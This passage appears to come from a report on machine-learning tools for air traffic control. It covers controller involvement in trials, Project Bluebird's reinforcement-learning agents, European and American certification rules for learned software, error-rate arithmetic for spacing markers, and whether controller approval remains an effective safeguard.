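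The controllers' union says that the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or introduction of SMART. Heathrow's experience gives that complaint some weight. NATS held workshops with controllers in 2010 and 2011 and ran simulations with them in 2012, three years before the launch. The simulations revealed a fault in the prototype, whose markers did not combine all the required gaps when an aircraft landed on the runway normally used for departures. They also led to a new requirement for gaps that let departures take off between those landings.

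The FAA can reply that SMART needs less preparation. It does not move aircraft closer together, people check its recommendations, and airlines already use software from the same company. That seems a fair argument for a shorter trial but a weaker one for leaving controllers out, since they handle the resulting traffic and would be the first to notice a sector filling up in an unfamiliar way.

### AI agents that issue instructions

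An AI agent that gives aircraft their headings, speeds and levels would take over part of the controller's job. In Britain, NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have worked on this since 2021 in Project Bluebird, which aims to produce an agent that can control a section of airspace in live trials alongside human controllers. The team trains and tests agents in a digital twin it has built, a detailed simulator of British en-route airspace.

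The project's 2026 study of action-stacking used the gradual penalty for small gaps described earlier. A controller might tell a pilot to turn 30 degrees, but a program learns faster if it chooses among a few small turns. The researchers therefore gave the agent only five actions and added software that merges a burst of small turns into one instruction. The agent followed a route about as well as one with 37 actions, and it issued far fewer instructions than one without the merging. Agents also learned to climb or descend to a given level and to keep two aircraft apart, but a busy sector has many more aircraft, and the agents' aircraft did not have to queue for a runway.

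The project's researchers have also described a way to test agents on the simulator exercises that trainee controllers take, with instructors as the judges. This is a much better test than a reward total because the profession already accepts the standard. It may still overestimate an agent's ability. An instructor who passes a trainee after a limited set of exercises assumes that the trainee will also act sensibly in situations the exercises left out, because people who do well in the exercises usually do. Nobody has shown that this holds for a trained network, and the drone-merging program described earlier did badly in unusual cases.

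Taking over from an agent is harder than losing a marker, because the controller inherits traffic that the agent arranged. The time available depends on where the aircraft are. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each get 15 miles closer in a minute, so a controller who needs a minute to understand the traffic may be too late. On final approach, all the aircraft fly in the same direction, so a follower that is 20 knots faster than its leader gets only a third of a mile closer in that minute, and a go-around is still possible.

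A simulator trial could measure whether controllers become slower to take over after working with the agent. The trainers would stop the agent at random moments, without warning, and time how long the controller takes to give the first correct instruction. They would repeat the test with the same people after six months and two years of working with the agent. If the times grow, the airport would have to give controllers regular practice without the agent, or keep enough space between aircraft to allow for a slower takeover.

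## What regulators require of a learned spacing tool

Before an air traffic provider starts using a spacing tool, it has to work out how the change could lead to an accident and show that the risk is acceptable, and a regulator may have to agree. Good results in simulations are not enough. Regulators built this process around software that people specify in full, and they are still working out how to apply it to trained models.

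### How a provider gets a change approved

In the European Union, Regulation 2017/373 requires a provider to assess the safety of any change to its functional system (its people, procedures and equipment). The provider must notify the national authority and, if the authority decides to review the change, wait for approval before using it. The equipment also needs its own attestation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* includes a December 2025 update to the specifications for attesting ground equipment.

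The FAA both runs the American air traffic service and oversees it. Staff who propose a change describe the system, list the hazards, and rate each hazard's severity, from minimal to catastrophic, and likelihood, from frequent to extremely improbable. A matrix combines the two ratings into a high, medium or low risk, and the change can't go ahead while any risk is high. A separate oversight office has to approve changes to separation minima. The agency is also moving about 200 people into one safety management office to take over work that five divisions did separately, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026).

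In both systems, severity and likelihood determine how carefully engineers have to build the software. European assessments often set the acceptable likelihood by comparison with current operations, much as EUROCONTROL did for the wake minima.

### A marker that looks right but is too close

A detailed public example of a safety assessment is SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022), by EUROCONTROL and NATS. It covers pairwise and weather-dependent separation minima and the display that shows them to controllers. The analysts considered three kinds of accident on final approach: a crash after a wake encounter, a mid-air collision, and a collision with an aircraft still on the runway.

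The analysts modelled a wake accident as a chain of events. A pilot slows too early or a controller gives a poor instruction, so the gap between two aircraft is about to fall below the minimum. If nobody corrects it, the follower ends up too close. If the leader's wake is still there, only a late avoiding action can prevent an encounter. The analysts required each event in the chain to happen no more often per approach than it does today.

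Because these limits apply per approach, accidents can still increase with traffic. If a runway handles 5 percent more landings at the same risk per landing, the expected number of accidents a year also rises by 5 percent. SESAR's overall target is to cut wake accidents on final approach by 0.33 percent, but that is relative to a hypothetical 2035 in which traffic has grown and safety has not improved since 2005.

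A display fault can itself create a hazard. If the markers vanish, controllers notice and can go back to the distance minima. The analysts treated "undetected corruption" of the marker as a separate hazard and gave it ten pages of causal analysis, more than any other hazard. A wrong aircraft type is one possible cause, so they suggested that pilots might confirm their type on the first radio call.

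Suppose a provider will accept one severe wake encounter caused by a wrong marker in 10 million landings. If controllers notice half of the wrong markers in time, and a strong wake is still in the way for 1 in 100 of the rest, the tool can show a wrong marker at most once in 50,000 landings. On a runway with 248,000 landings a year, that allows about five wrong markers a year. But a faulty wind reading could misplace the markers for 30 aircraft in a row, and the provider could tolerate only one such fault about every six years.

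Under smaller minima, an aircraft that ends up too close behind its leader is more likely to meet a wake than it would be under the old distances. The SESAR analysts planned to argue qualitatively that the display prevents enough of these cases to make up for the added risk. That argument seems reasonable for a conventional tool, given the results at Heathrow. It would be weaker for a learned tool, which could add spacing errors of its own.

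### From hazard to software level

Air traffic engineers in Europe use this analysis to assign a software assurance level, or SWAL. The standard ED-153 has four levels, of which SWAL 1 is the most demanding. The choice depends on how bad the worst credible effect of a software failure is and how likely the failure is to cause it. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, publishes ED-153 and also ED-109A, which has six assurance levels.

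Under ED-109A, tests at level 3 must run every statement in the program. At level 2 they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level 1 they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers must also trace the code to the requirements and back.

Suppose one requirement is that the marker must never be closer than the radar minimum. An engineer can point to the line of code that compares the two distances and write a test that would fail if the line were wrong. Reviewers can also trace from the code back to the requirements to find functions that nobody asked for.

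As described earlier, neither tracing nor coverage works on a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. A programmer who corrects one line of conventional code can work out which other parts of the program it affects, but retraining a network on another month of landings may change every weight, so engineers have to repeat the tests.

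### Learning assurance

EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, is to examine the data and the training as closely as engineers examine code. Developers must give good reason to believe that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well enough on cases that were not in its training data.

Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions for which they are building the model. For a spacing predictor, this might be one runway, a list of 60 aircraft types, and winds between a 5-knot tailwind and a 40-knot headwind. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, explains that the domain serves as a substitute for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a rule, but they can show that the model was within its declared limits.

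They then collect data that represent the domain, keep the test flights separate, and quantify how much worse the model may perform on new cases. They must also show that the deployed model behaves like the one they trained. A domain defined as a list of ranges can still include combinations with almost no data, like the turboprop in strong wind described earlier.

EASA has sponsored a two-year project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of producing this evidence. SafeOPS, another European project, has written guidelines that apply learning assurance to a decision-support tool for air traffic controllers.

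EASA also classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 0, AI only processes information in the background. At Level 1, it helps a person who makes the decisions. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person oversees it, and a Level 3 system runs with little or no human intervention. A marker on a radar display would probably be Level 1, although a controller who always follows it makes few of the decisions.

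### Rules and standards in December 2026

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These apply to air traffic tools only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires lawmakers to take them into account when they write aviation rules. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

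AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. That proposal would apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation, and EASA has said it intends to amend Regulation 2017/373 and the ground equipment rules, among others. However, EASA's September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities listed only the first proposal (EASA, 2026).

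EASA's concept papers give more detail but are not binding. In June, EASA (2026) announced that its latest draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3.

EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are writing a joint standard that covers both aircraft and air traffic systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. According to their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue allows only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It doesn't apply to anything more critical than SWAL 2, or the equivalent level C for aircraft, and it leaves out human factors and information security. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft.

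The FAA has worked project by project. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* tells developers to use existing safety rules where they are adequate and to start with low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The roadmap covers aircraft and in-flight systems, so it offers no method for a landing scheduler on the ground. The agency's normal risk process still applies to such a tool, as does a U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) policy on the AI that the department's own staff use.

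Collins Aerospace provided one of the test cases, a Recommended Cruise Level function that uses a small neural network to suggest an altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, the conditions it was meant for, and its training data, along with test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA accepted this approach for a function at level D, the lowest level at which a failure still has some effect on safety.

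| Document | Coverage | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, with aviation handled through its own rules | In force since 1 August 2024 |
| EASA AI Roadmap 2.0 | EASA's plan for AI | Published May 2023 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024, not binding |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 | Draft of 3 June 2026, comments closed 12 August |
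| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for AI | Proposed 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Supervised learning, up to SWAL 2 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EUROCAE report on reinforcement learning | Gaps in ED-324 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | AI in aircraft | Published 2024 |
| US Department of Transportation policy | The department's own use of AI | Dated 26 August 2026 |

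The two sides also want somewhat different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA finds ED-324 too focused on the development process and wants measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. This approach suits a spacing predictor because its predictions can be compared with the time each aircraft actually took to land.

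### Three designs under these rules

An airport could use learning in three ways, and the rules for each are very different. The levels below are estimates, since a real assessment would depend on the airport and on what the controller does.

| | Learned predictor with fallback | Learned scheduler inside a separation check | Learned scheduler acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA level | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
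| Typical training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Fits the first issue of ED-324 | Yes, up to SWAL 2 | Only with supervised training | No |

#### A learned predictor with a fallback

A tool like EUROCONTROL's COAST, which predicts flying times and adds a buffer, comes closest to what regulators could approve. Its developers would need recorded landings that represent the airport's traffic, excluding visual approaches, which would teach the model illegal gaps. They would test it on flights not used in any earlier step. They would also have to show that the fallback takes over wherever the model fails its coverage tests, and that someone will notice when the model's errors grow.

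Connecting the model's error rate to the hazard is harder. When a conventional tool shows a wrong marker, it is usually because something has failed, but a trained model will also show some markers slightly too close to the aircraft ahead when nothing has failed. A few of its errors will be large.

Suppose a spacing tool uses the flying-time model described earlier, which has a root mean square error of 6.3 seconds, and a buffer that leaves 2 percent of gaps too small. At 140 knots, a gap is half a mile short when the error exceeds the buffer by almost 13 seconds. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens about once in 47,000 landings, close to the limit of 1 in 50,000 in the earlier example. If they follow the longer-tailed Laplace distribution, it happens about once in 900 landings, even with the same 2 percent target.

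More data can show which figure is closer to the truth for common aircraft. About 150,000 landings without a large error would support a rate below 1 in 50,000, and the busy runway handles that many in about seven months. An aircraft type that lands once a day would take more than 400 years to reach that number. Mathematical bounds on performance with new data are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Nobody knows how to show such a low rate for rare aircraft, so the tool has to use the fallback for them.

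#### A learned scheduler inside a separation check

In this design, much of the safety evidence concerns conventional code. Engineers can trace the separation check to its requirements, test it and prove that it rejects illegal gaps. EASA similarly suggests in the September paper that an AI-based tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

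A separation check can't establish whether controllers have time to carry out the new order, or whether an aircraft in distress should have gone first. A safety assessment also has to look for errors that would make both the check and the scheduler give wrong results, such as a wrong aircraft type in the flight plan.

How far the check lowers the demands on the network is still an open question. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA doesn't relax the assurance level because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system, and the FAA took the same position with Collins. A provider would instead have to argue that the check makes the network's dangerous outputs harmless. Safety engineers accept that kind of argument for conventional systems, but Europe is still commissioning the research for trained models. One call listed by CORDIS is for a "safety filter" that uses expert rules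 to accept or reject a model's predictions.

The provider would also need simulations with controllers to measure workload and late changes to the landing order. The trial on live traffic described earlier, which sends nothing to controllers, would show how often the check rejects the network's schedules. The essay on EASA's draft describes such "shadow operations" as a source of evidence.

There is no accepted limit on how often a scheduler may propose an order that is legal but hard for controllers to handle. There is also no accepted way to show that a test set represents all the queues the scheduler might face, since even 20 aircraft can arrive in too many combinations of type and timing to test them all. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is "learned" AI in the FAA's terms, but the first issue of ED-324 does not cover it.

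#### A learned scheduler acting alone

No published standard gives a provider a way to get approval for a learned scheduler with no check and no controller behind it. A bad schedule could then put two aircraft too close together with only the pilots left to notice. The scheduler would probably need the highest software level, SWAL 1, but ED-324 stops at SWAL 2. EASA has a similar limit for aircraft and will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B (Bezzecchi et al.).

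A simulator could produce the 30 million accident-free landings needed to support an accident rate below 1 in 10 million. The provider would then have to show that the simulated pilots, wind and traffic match reality closely enough to reproduce events that rare, and nobody knows how to do that. Formal verification doesn't solve this problem, because current tools can prove properties of a scheduling network only for inputs close to a given case.

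According to the mefby essay, EASA's June draft considers two kinds of oversight for Level 3, either a person who steps in when the system raises an alert or an independent system that monitors it. An airport that chose the independent system would again have a scheduler whose decisions a separate system checks.

### The complaint that the rules are too slow

Manufacturers have reason to be frustrated. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that different European and American rules could force companies to certify the same system twice, and that the cost might make some safety improvements uneconomic. The joint standard is also late. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and expected to publish in June 2026, but the target is now 31 December 2026. Maru trained the Orly scheduler in about 40 hours,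 while the EUROCAE report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027 and will only identify gaps.

A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also found uncertainty about how to certify learned systems. Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA sets no dates for AI milestones, while EASA's roadmap expects pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade. However, Andrew Mitchell, who runs training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told the trade publication Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

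For landing schedules, though, waiting does little harm. Exact algorithms already order a few dozen aircraft in seconds, and EUROCONTROL expects COAST to add at most 5 percent to peak landings in light wind. The rules also haven't stopped less critical uses. The FAA deployed SMART, in a role that does not separate aircraft, to all 22 en-route centres within about five months of the contract. The case for moving faster is stronger for learned predictors, because the evidence is easier to collect and the standard is nearly ready.

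EASA's June draft would allow a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall to drop one assurance level, except where a failure would be catastrophic. A provider would need evidence that the learned tool itself reduces wake encounters or losses of separation. Extra landings would not count as a safety benefit.

Some pilots think the rules may already allow too much. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems nobody can inspect are unsuitable for safety-critical work. That position would rule out both Level 2 and Level 3 scheduling, even with a proven separation check.

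### Whether a controller's approval protects anyone

Many proposals have a controller accept or reject each suggestion, which lowers the EASA level because a person makes the decision. But EASA warned in the September paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants applicants to show that the human role is realistic in abnormal situations, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system.

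A controller can reject an obviously bad suggestion, such as a Light close behind a Super, but a small error doesn't look wrong on the screen. If the marker should be 4.7 miles behind the leader and the tool draws it at 4.4, the controller would have to repeat the tool's calculation with independent wind data to catch the error, while 40 aircraft an hour are arriving. In the Heathrow simulations, controllers who had markers also looked less at the flight strips that would have shown a wrong aircraft type.

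A controller's approval also becomes a weaker safeguard as the system improves, because the controller gets less practice at catching errors. If 1 suggestion in 1,000 is wrong and the controller sees 40 an hour, a wrong one appears about every 25 hours of work. If the developers cut the errors to 1 in 100,000, the system is much safer, but the controller may work 2,500 hours, which could be two years at the radar screen, with almost no practice at catching errors.

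A provider can measure how often controllers catch the tool's errors by planting wrong suggestions of different sizes in simulator runs, without warning, and counting how many the controllers accept. It can repeat the test after controllers have used the tool for a year. The result belongs in the hazard calculation. In the marker example, the tool would be allowed about 25 errors a year if controllers caught 90 percent of them, but only two or three if they caught none.
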